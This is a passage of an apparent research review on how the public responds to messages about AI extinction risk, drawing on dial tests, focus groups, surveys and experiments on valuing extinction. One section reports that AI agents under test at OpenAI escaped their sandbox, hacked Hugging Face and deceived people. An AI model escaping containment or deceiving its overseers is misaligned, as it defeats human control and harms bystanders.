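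The experiments tested stories about existential risk in general, so they do not distinguish between the four framings. A fairness message might draw attention to present-day harms, since many people already have complaints about who gains from AI. An expected-value message might draw attention away from those harms, because readers may compare them with 80 million expected deaths, or even 100 trillion, and almost any harm looks negligible beside such numbers. Nobody has shown that readers react in this way, but the result for existential-risk stories as a group does not rule it out.

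Concern can also spread in the other direction, from present-day harms to humanity's future. In the environmental experiment, people who read negative messages about energy and emissions became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, well beyond what chance would explain. They also became about 6 points more pessimistic about its effect on their own lives and on their work, but those two results disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out their statistical adjustments for age, income and other differences. Positive messages about the environment did not spread to people's other views of AI in the same way.

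This gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with familiar harms. The support is limited because a person can expect AI to be bad for humanity without thinking it will kill everyone.

The FrameWorks project suggests that a campaign about present-day harms can also have the opposite effect. Its first recommendation is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. In early survey tests, people who read this definition became less likely to think AI was developing consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute counts that as a success because it regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that keeps people from thinking about bias and what humans can do about it.

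An advocate worried about extinction would count the same result as a loss, or at least a risk. A system could escape human control without being aware of anything, but someone who has just learned that AI is only pattern-finding, and that humans are involved at every stage, may find it harder to believe in a machine that nobody can stop. The environmental messages and the FrameWorks definition were both about AI as it exists today, but the messages described something that uses as much energy as a country, while the definition described a data tool that people control. A campaign that hopes to move its audience from today's harms to extinction would probably do better with a description like the one in the environmental messages.

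## Focus groups, dial tests and people's own reasons

In 2026 Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, tested a script that moves listeners from today's harms to catastrophe. It ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, then tested a rewritten script on 13 and 20 August. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script did not make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, but the August script, which replaced a set of warnings with a news story, did.

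### A warning and an incident

The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Some of the conservatives may have seen the warnings as marketing, as about a quarter of Americans did in Politico's poll.

Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident at OpenAI became public. AI agents that the company was testing had escaped their "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain them, and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the escape, the hacking and the deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about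 future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

Recklessness framing probably gains the most from this, since an accusation of carelessness means little to someone who sees no danger. The Hugging Face story shows both danger and carelessness, because an AI system did something alarming and the company had failed to prevent it. Engagious used the story this way, and its script then argued that regulation is necessary because the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

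The story could also support other complaints. A consent message could present Hugging Face as the first bystander, since it never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An expected-value message could use the escape to make the probability it gives more believable. Engagious tested neither version, so its result favours using a real incident as evidence but doesn't show which moral complaint to pair with it.

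Even the effect of the incident is uncertain, because the script, the participants and the news all changed between rounds. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed some sceptics. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim had failed because people who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber. Engagious' summary gives no group sizes or dial scores and doesn't name a client, so readers cannot judge how large the "sizable" effect was or whether someone with a stake in the result paid for the research. To isolate the effect of the incident, a researcher would have to randomly assign people, in the same week, to scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

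Surprise may also have contributed to the effect. Someone who already knows about Hugging Face may have changed their mind when they first heard about it, or decided then that it didn't matter.

Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious thinks the films may instead have given people a familiar reference point, though its own script had just mentioned Hollywood. A film could plausibly have either effect, depending on whether the listener has also heard of a similar real event.

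### Support for safeguards without fear of catastrophe

Engagious also described six safeguards:

- testing of AI systems by the US Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres.

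In the July round, participants supported these six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for incident reporting may therefore not need to persuade people about extinction risk. A campaign to ban superintelligence would be harder, because a company could comply with all six measures and still build it. Only the measure on data centres is about public permission, and that permission is for a building in people's own area.

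Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently. Some conservative men pointed out that American restraint would not bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their objection is a particular problem for consent messages, because Americans could vote against superintelligence and still be exposed to one that someone else built.

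Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises. They also did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. If people doubt AI's benefits, the risk of extinction has less to outweigh in an expected-value message.

### Five messages in Britain

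Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the study that sorts the British public into six mindsets about AI, publishes the scores that Engagious leaves out. The survey ran from 27 November to 19 December 2025, with 2,774 adults after weighting. Each person heard five recorded messages in random order and moved a slider between 0 and 100, starting from a neutral 50, to show how persuasive they found each moment. After each message, they gave it a considered rating. Stone (2026) states in *The UK AI Compass* that philanthropic money paid for the work and that no funder influenced the findings.

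The five messages called for an independent AI regulator, copyright protection, a say for workers, safeguards against "runaway risks", and innovation under clear rules. The message on runaway risks, which called for keeping AI under human control, scored 53.9 ten seconds in, while the others scored between 61.4 and 62.5. It finished at 66.1, still the lowest of the five, and then fell to 49.7 while people were thinking it over.

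The runaway-risk message did better in the considered ratings. The group Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, who are nearly all worried about AI and hardly trust the government to control it, gave it 77, close to the 79 they gave the regulator message. The innovation message had the best opening of the five but the lowest considered rating overall, 67.1. These results are therefore more discouraging for a campaigner buying ten-second advertisements than for one planning public meetings.

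Diffusion thinks the runaway-risk message mainly engages people who already follow AI closely. But even the most receptive mindset finished at 67.9, less than two points above the average, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have raised scores much.

Diffusion concludes that a message does best when it names who is responsible, identifies a concrete harm and offers a remedy. This matches Engagious' experience, but five messages on five different subjects are too few to establish it. Diffusion reports that only the innovation message lacked a villain, so the runaway-risk message must have had one, and it still started badly.

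The message with the highest considered rating, 75.4, argued that AI companies should have to get creators' consent and pay them before using their work. At the line "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest climb in the test. People evidently respond to the complaint that a company took something without asking.

It is doubtful how far the copyright message's success carries over to extinction risk. The message was also about payment, and it blamed technology firms led by American billionaires, so consent was only part of its appeal. The FrameWorks Institute's American messages about consent to data use had no such success. Both the copyright message and the FrameWorks messages were about a permission that each person can refuse.

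Fairness did well in a separate question. Asked to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 63.5% of British respondents chose the first and 27.1% the second. Support for the first was 90% among Green voters and 55% among backers of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, while Conservatives split almost evenly. Americans showed little interest in messages about inequality in the Seismic ranking test, but the British respondents were choosing only between billionaires and business growth, and did not have to rank billionaires against jobs or children.

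Diffusion also tested a "wealth" argument and a "takeover" argument for regulating AI, each against a pro-innovation argument. Both won easily, and takeover did slightly better than wealth among the most populist mindsets. The takeover result fits poorly with the slow start of the runaway-risk message and is a reason not to dismiss messages about losing control based on one recording.

In the same study, 44% of Reform voters viewed Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Greens. If Americans divide in a similar way, Engagious should have put off more liberals than conservatives by quoting Musk, yet it was liberals who found the July warnings convincing. Dislike of Musk therefore probably doesn't explain the conservatives' reaction, although Altman or Amodei may have put them off. In Diffusion's focus groups, nobody could name anyone they trusted on AI.

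### Complaints that people volunteer

Diffusion held those focus groups online between 13 and 17 April 2026, with 48 people in five groups. Participants in every group complained about who gains from AI. "Not us. Just the billionaires," said one participant, Mira (all the names are pseudonyms). Diffusion describes the complaint as unprompted, although Mira was answering a question about who would benefit. The view was also common in the survey, where 68% expected AI to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations most, and 10% expected working people and the middle class to gain most.

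Complaints about power often came with it. Diane, a former teacher, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Rory, who works in the health service, thought the technology industry had written the government's position on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when people in Seismic's focus groups talked about work, they often returned to respect and to how replaceable they felt, which suggests they feared losing dignity as well as wages. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation's report on its five-country survey, similarly describes people who expect AI to make their lives worse in deeply personal ways.

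This resentment did not extend to the risk of extinction. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, told Diffusion's researchers that companies would make ordinary people dependent on AI, then cut corners and pay fewer salaries to make more money. When the discussion turned to losing control of AI, she called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss about computers in the year 2000. Another participant, Freya, said that people could just pull the plug. Kirstie was already angry at the companies but unconvinced of the danger, and a consent campaign that kept telling her nobody had asked her permission would not address her doubt.

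An account of AI agents escaping from a test directly answers Freya. Her group met three months before the Hugging Face incident, so she may think differently now, or she may say that somebody did eventually stop those agents.

Feeling powerless can also lead people to give up. Diffusion traced 282 chains of reasoning through the transcripts, from the things people mentioned to the values they thought were at stake. Chains that began with AI or ChatGPT tended to lead to machines "outrunning us", then to dread, and finally to a loss of control over one's own life. These came mostly from people who thought nobody would act, while chains that began with the rich and powerful came mostly from people who still thought institutions could do something. Diffusion therefore advises campaigners to name the people responsible before describing the harm.

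If that is right, a consent message such as "Nobody asked you" may confirm what a resigned listener already believes, unless it also offers a way to be heard. Recklessness and fairness messages always involve a culprit, but an expected-value message may not. The map, however, is one researcher's reading of the transcripts, cross-checked with an AI model. He classed only 9 of the 48 people as resigned and 13 as hopeful of action. The other 26 were a mixture.

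No test directly compared messages about dependence on American technology with messages about existential risk, although Diffusion also uses the map to explain why the first outperform the second. Diffusion measured the effect of mentioning American dependence by randomly varying the wording of a survey question. Of those who read a neutral version, 53% said it was extremely or very important for Britain to develop its own AI, compared with 63% when the question mentioned relying on the United States. This is good evidence that people care who controls the technology, but the increase can't be compared with a dial score because the two use different scales.

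Groups of this size cannot show how many people in the country feel they have no say. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) used a method that could. It recorded the spoken answers of 1,087 American adults to open questions about AI, then sorted the answers into categories. With that many answers, a researcher could count how often people bring up permission, greed or carelessness unprompted.

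### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023, Rethink Priorities counted the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of 1,101 Americans, of whom 342 disagreed and explained why. Researchers sorted the explanations by theme, and one comment could count towards several.

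| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will kill us much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are the greater danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down a text message reliably |
| AI will stay under control | 8.8% | People program it, so it does what they say |
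| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | A computer has no emotions, so no reason to take over |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |

These are shares of the objectors, so the 36% comes to about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed. The sample was young and unweighted. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may invent a reason after disagreeing, in which case answering that reason might not change their minds. The survey tested no messages, so we can only infer what each reason implies for the four framings.

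People complained about priorities partly because the statement names pandemics and nuclear war, which invites a comparison that many objected to. Advocates who use an expected-value message are trying to show that AI ranks high in that comparison, and they could persuade someone who accepts the probability. But someone who finds it absurd to mention AI alongside nuclear war will probably find 80 million expected deaths even more absurd. Messages about consent, fairness and recklessness can avoid the comparison, because you can want a drunk driver off the road without thinking that drunk driving is worse than nuclear war. Among people who disagreed, the objection was more common in younger people (43.3%) than in older ones (27.8%), so advocates who speak to students have more reason to avoid ranking the world's problems.

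None of the four framings can persuade people who say AI will not cause extinction until something changes their minds about the danger. Some of them did accept that AI needs careful monitoring. Messages about consent, fairness and recklessness could still work on these people if they were about a smaller harm instead of extinction.

The objection "not yet" suits a consent message better than the others, because permission has to come before the risk. A recklessness message needs evidence that present systems are already getting out of hand, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face provides some. The objection is harder to answer with an expected-value message, because people who think the danger is distant can hope that someone will fix the problem in time, which lowers the probability they would multiply by the harm. It helps fairness messages little, though they can still point out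 that the companies are already profiting. The objection has probably weakened since 2023, when a respondent could reasonably judge AI by Siri.

People who trusted humans to stay in control, or who thought a computer without feelings could not be dangerous, disagreed with the statement on factual grounds, which a moral complaint doesn't address. They would need to hear how a system without emotions could still act against its makers' wishes. A documented escape is a more promising place to start than a percentage or an accusation.

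The framings differ most clearly in how they can answer the objection that AI will bring benefits. Someone arguing from expected value has to count those benefits, which may outweigh a small risk. Someone arguing from fairness can ask who will receive them, and someone arguing from consent can say that a useful product does not entitle its maker to gamble with other people's lives. A message about recklessness may suit these objectors best. Several of them already wanted AI to have rules or controls, and people who look forward to a technology have good reason to want its makers to be careful.

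## Experiments on how people value preventing extinction

An expected-value message that counts future generations assumes that losing humanity's whole future would be far worse than losing nearly everyone alive today. It can fail even with people who accept the danger, if they don't share that assumption. Psychologists have tested whether the public does. Their experiments were about extinction in general, and AI was at most one of several possible causes.

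### Nearly everyone or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the basic test. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone, then asked which step is the greater loss, from peace to 99% dead or from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second because only extinction rules out recovery.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned this into an experiment with 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the non-extinction case to 80%, which makes recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and extinction.

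With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts only living people should therefore find the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead four times as bad as the step from 80% dead to extinction. If they also count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, they should find the second step more than a million times as bad as the first.

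Only 23% of the British participants thought the step to extinction was greater. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to versions with different wording and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who gave that answer.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
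| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a very good future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions make the immediate suffering less prominent, and more people chose the step to extinction in these versions, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims, and by that standard killing 80% already accounts for most of the harm.

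The reminder was that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It resembles an expected-value message about future generations, without the probability. The reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, so the first answer many people give is not a settled conviction. Some of the increase may be a demand effect, because the text included a request to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences.

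The percentages also leave out people who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order. In Britain, this excluded 22% of those who saw the reminder and 17% of those who saw no prompt. If they are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share who did find it uniquely bad is 19% with no prompt, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future, so the main result holds.

A campaigner would find it hard to reproduce the effect of the very good future, because the researchers simply told participants to imagine a world without war, crime or depression. In a separate survey they ran, 183 Americans expected, on average, a future about as good as the present. Participants in Engagious' dial tests also doubted many of the promised benefits of AI. If a campaigner did convince people that a wonderful future was possible, some might want AI companies to build it faster.

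People who work to prevent extinction answer very differently from the public, though the evidence comes from a tiny sample. Schubert and colleagues recruited some through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups, and 24 of the 28 who ranked the unprompted outcomes as expected chose the step to extinction. Someone in this group could easily write a message about trillions of lost lives without noticing that most readers do not share its premise.

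An expected-value message doesn't need that premise, since it can count only people alive today. Of those 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needs to be prevented. So the unprompted answers weaken the case for counting future generations, but not the case for mentioning extinction.

### How likely extinction has to be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked where preventing extinction should rank among society's problems. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

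The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in a Chinese sample of 143. The same groups put the actual chance at 5% and 15%, respectively. In expected deaths, the typical American's estimate of the risk amounts to 400 million, while their threshold for making prevention the top priority amounts to 2.4 billion.

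These answers may be rational. Whether a policy is worth funding depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and a person might think the risk is 5% but that nobody knows how to reduce it. In the 2022 survey, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone who expects only a slight reduction could still doubt that the effort is worth the money.

Coleman and colleagues found that people's answers about extinction changed when they first considered a smaller disaster, which makes the answers harder to defend as expected-value reasoning. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

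Even the lower figure, 9.5%, is 760 times the highest threshold that expected deaths alone could justify. If the city were certain to be destroyed, one million people would die, which equals the expected toll of a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would therefore put preventing extinction first whenever its probability was above 1 in 8,000, even if the city's destruction was certain.

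The comparison also had no detectable effect on priorities. Participants weighed extinction against five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. The average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who had not. Those who had considered the city accepted that a smaller chance of extinction, often below their own estimate, would be enough to make preventing it the top priority, but they gave it about the same priority as the other group did.

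Another experiment came closer to testing the expected-value argument. Coleman's team spent 10 to 15 minutes training some of its 568 American participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause. One exercise involved an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for. The trained participants evidently learned the method, since 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply it to the questions about extinction.

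The trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did, with averages of −0.69 and −0.68. Given the size of the groups, the training is unlikely to have had an effect of more than about a quarter of a point. The median threshold changed little, from 22% to 20%. The only large change was in the median estimate of the chance of extinction, which fell from 12% to 5%, the opposite of what an advocate would want. Perhaps the practice with unlikely disasters made small probabilities seem more natural.

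This is probably the most discouraging result for expected-value messages, but it does not establish how a real message would perform. People in the training learned a method and supplied their own numbers, whereas a campaign would supply the numbers and ask for something specific, such as a pause. People may reasonably hesitate to move money from hospitals to extinction research and still sign a petition against superintelligence, which requires no sacrifice they can see.

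Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But the two groups given no training or prompt answered nearly the same question about priorities two months apart, and averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. That gap is much larger than the effect of either intervention. Participants in the city experiment had all just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, which may have made extinction seem more urgent. If so, priorities can change, though more in response to a vivid possibility than to a calculation.

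### Insensitivity to large numbers

Psychologists have long suspected that people value lives less as the numbers grow. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was less beneficial when more lives were at risk, an effect the researchers called "psychophysical numbing." For example, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 might seem better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000.

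The finding has only partly been replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated two of the original studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They found numbing both times they repeated one study, but in all three attempts at the other, people preferred to save the smaller proportion. Two of these three reversals were about as large as the original effect or larger. The researchers suggest that how people compare the options may matter, along with their ideology and knowledge.

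This kind of numbing also does not easily explain indifference to extinction. It concerns the proportion of threatened people who are saved, and a policy that prevents extinction saves all of them.

Research on fear bears more directly on whether a larger death toll makes a warning stronger. In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) found across seven experiments that people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but did not fear one that could kill 1,000 any more than one that could kill 100. The researchers think people are especially sensitive to losing a group the size of their social circle, which rarely has more than about 100 active contacts.

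If fear levels off that early, raising the death toll from 80 million to 100 trillion should add almost no fear, though this extrapolates a long way from 1,000 deaths. Extinction would also kill the reader's entire social circle, which a disaster elsewhere would not, so the same theory suggests that "you and everyone you know" would frighten people more than a larger total. A consent message can easily include that phrase, but so can any of the others.

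The lower threshold after the city question shows that people are at least somewhat sensitive to scale. People can also support a pause without being sensitive to scale. Someone could think the deaths of 80% and 100% of humanity are about equally terrible, feel no more afraid of the larger number, and still favour a pause because either outcome would be intolerable.

### Concern for future generations

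Other research suggests that people care about future generations more than the unprompted answers imply. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In every country except Latvia (48%), most people agreed that reform should benefit future generations even if it meant some sacrifices now. But respondents could have taken "future generations" to mean their own grandchildren, and "some sacrifices" doesn't specify how much they would have to give up.

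American support for specific measures is also high. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about 20 measures, and at least 70% supported each one. However, the researchers had chosen the 20 most popular measures from a list of 50. Several, such as having federal judges retire at 75 and making polling stations easier to reach, also have an obvious appeal to people alive today, who could support them without considering future generations.

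Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, report that both legal experts and laypeople want the law to protect the long-term future much more than it does. According to Verfassungsblog, the gap between current and desired protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group in the surveys, including animals and the environment. The gap could be large because current protection is so low, so it does not show that people value the far future as much as the present.

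People may also value humanity's survival without adding up the lives it would contain. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a small, long-lasting humanity, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one. In the 2026 paper, the strongest reasons people gave for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. A message about losing everything humans have built could appeal to those reasons without mentioning 10^16 lives.

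Philosophical arguments can strengthen concern for the distant future, at least briefly. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested this in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*. In their first experiment, 1,033 Americans either watched ten minutes of a lecture by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, read four pages of his book, or filled in a personality questionnaire. The lecture raised agreement with longtermist beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations and support for legal reform by 0.30. The book raised agreement by 0.21 but had no detectable effect on support for reform.

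In a second experiment, participants could promise part of a possible $10 prize to a charity that protects the long-term future. Both the lecture and the book, now with a short writing exercise, increased donations by about 0.2 standard deviations. The book did so without detectably changing beliefs, so a change in philosophy may not be why people gave.

The third experiment had a better comparison, a philosophy lecture on another topic. Scores for longtermist beliefs averaged 71 out of 100 after MacAskill's lecture and 66 after the other. Participants could then do rounds of a tedious number-spotting task to earn money for the same charity, and both groups agreed to about 3.4 rounds on average. The researchers point out that people with stronger longtermist beliefs did more rounds, but only the lectures were randomised, so people who were already generous may have both held stronger beliefs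 and done more rounds.

Law and colleagues tested a shorter exercise, also from MacAskill. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would later walk, then read that harm matters equally whether it happens in a week or a century. In an online sample of 975, the exercise raised concern for future generations and support for policies to protect them. In a nationally representative sample of 1,004, it raised concern by 0.32 standard deviations, but the increase in policy support, 0.06 standard deviations, was not statistically significant.

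## Why the studies cannot yet separate the framings

The glass bottle exercise tested a single argument, but most tests of messages about AI compare texts that differ in several ways. Readers of the best-scoring text in Wilson's pilot may have responded to the companies' carelessness, to the familiar business setting, or just to a good story. Trippenbach and colleagues matched the length of their messages but varied the subject and the tactic.

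For anyone comparing consent with expected value, the worst fault in the existing research is that the messages differ in several ways at once. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of their combined effect.

Who delivers the message may matter less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short text in favour of a little-known policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The texts raised support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, and the label made no significant difference. Brodeur's team found much the same with a scientist and a journalist. But the 95% interval in the labelling experiment is consistent with an advantage of up to 2.9 points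 for the human expert, and neither study used a speaker whom many listeners already disliked.

### Ratings and measured persuasion

Several of the rankings, including those from the MaxDiff test and the British slider scores, depend on how compelling people found each message. Such ratings are a weak guide to which messages change people's minds. In 151 comparisons between two messages, drawn from 35 studies, the higher-rated message was the more persuasive one only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

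*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages. It found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to its subject. But this correlation compares people, and a campaigner needs to know whether the messages with higher ratings are also the more persuasive ones.

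The message people rate higher can produce less support for a pause, even when ratings and support are strongly correlated. Suppose three people read a consent message, rate it 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and report support for a pause of 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. Three others read an expected-value message, rate it 4, 6 and 8, and report support of 45, 65 and 85. The correlation between ratings and support across all six people is 0.9. The consent message has the higher average rating, 7 against 6, but average support is higher among those who read the expected-value message, 65 against 60.

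Like agreement in a poll, a high rating for a message may reflect what people already believed. For example, the National Communication Association says smokers may think better of anti-smoking messages because they are already trying to quit.

Professional judgement is no substitute for testing the messages. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the effects of 172 messages no better than members of the public did. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance.

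Asking about policy support or intentions instead of observing behaviour seems to be a smaller fault. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. However, in experiments where AI models persuaded people to sign petitions, effects on attitudes did not detectably correlate with effects on behaviour. These results are hard to reconcile, but the 317 studies probably deserve more weight for written messages because they cover 22 kinds of message variation.

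The top message in a well-designed survey may still be the wrong one for a real campaign. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, put the correlation between a message's effect in a survey and its effect in the field at about 0.5, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. They found only one public health study that had tested the same messages both ways, using four texts about COVID-19 vaccination. In the survey, adding a video helped and "ownership" language did not, while in the field the ownership language helped and the video did not. The text with both features came top in the survey and did nearly as well as the winner in the field, so it would have been a good choice for a campaign even though the survey results were misleading about which feature helped.

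### How long the effect lasts

Most of the AI studies measured opinions within minutes of the message. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, ran 18 experiments on other political subjects and surveyed participants again about 10 days later. On average, about half the original effect remained. That persistence is also mild evidence that demand effects do not explain the whole effect, since the pressure to please the researchers should have gone by then.

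Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of the things a person takes into account. A framing increases the weight of something the person already had in mind, while new information adds something to the sum. He expected the effect of new information to last longer than the effect of a framing, and his results strongly supported this.

If that applies to AI, the message that works best on the day may not work best a month later. A consent message mostly reminds people of something they already know, that nobody asked them. Many people learn something new from a recklessness message about the Hugging Face break-in. They may also learn something new from an expected-value message if they have never heard an expert's probability, although the multiplication itself adds no new fact. On this theory, the effect of the consent message should fade fastest.

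There is also a reason to expect the opposite, because some research suggests that opinions based on moral reasons are more stable. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* starts from that research. Its three-stage experiment, with 4,488 people, compared videos that explicitly called the issue a matter of right and wrong with similar videos that did not. An experiment on the consent sentence could follow the same plan. Until someone runs one, we can only guess the order in which the framings fade.

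Repeating a message makes its effect last longer, but only for a while. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a climate experiment with 2,588 people, 32% of the effect of one message remained after a week, compared with 83% for three messages. The three messages did not persuade people more than one did, and their advantage in durability had gone after eight weeks, when only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. A short-lived effect could be enough for a petition that people sign on the spot, but a campaign for a law that takes two years to pass needs a lasting effect or the budget to keep repeating its message.

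### Replies from opponents

Hardly any of the tests include the obvious reply from opponents of a pause, that if these companies stop, China or a less careful company will build superintelligence anyway. AI Impacts attached objections to its arguments in one small round, and Engagious tested an opposing script, but that script was about the benefits of AI.

The reply that rivals would carry on could weaken some framings more than others. Suppose a pause would remove a 5% extinction risk entirely, saving an average of 400 million lives. If rivals carry on and the pause only lowers the risk to 4%, it saves an average of 80 million, which makes the expected-value argument five times weaker. The consent complaint still stands, but a national pause would no longer resolve it. The recklessness framing may be weakened most, because a company accused of racing can say that it is the careful one and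 that the alternative is worse.

Research on other subjects suggests that replies matter. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) surveyed the same people about climate change in four waves and found that sceptical opinion content eroded the effects of accurate reporting. This does not show that opposing messages always cancel each other out, or that they would change the order of the four framings. But a pause depends so heavily on what rivals do that leaving out the reply about rivals is probably a more serious weakness than relying on stated policy support.

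### Sponsors and old results

An advocacy group that sponsors a message test can affect the result without falsifying anything, for example by writing a better message for its favourite argument or by not publishing a disappointing test.

Researchers can limit both problems by committing to the messages and the analysis in advance. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, which tested the 10 most-cited strategies on the attitudes and behaviour of 13,544 Americans in a single experiment. They had first repeated earlier research on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that any of them persuaded. Much of the advice about AI messages rests on one study that nobody has repeated.

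The age of the results is harder to fix. The MaxDiff test, Diffusion's slider scores and the British trial all came before the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation. People might now find a recklessness message more believable, or it might add little because they have heard it so often.

Election research suggests that rankings of messages go out of date. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every test that left-leaning American campaigns ran through one company in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. It checked common theories, such as that advertisements work better when they are negative, give new facts or make people angry, and found limited evidence at best for any of them. Features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in similar races in 2020. The link between anger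 and action in the British trial is therefore not a good enough reason on its own to choose an accusing message.

### An experiment that would isolate the framings

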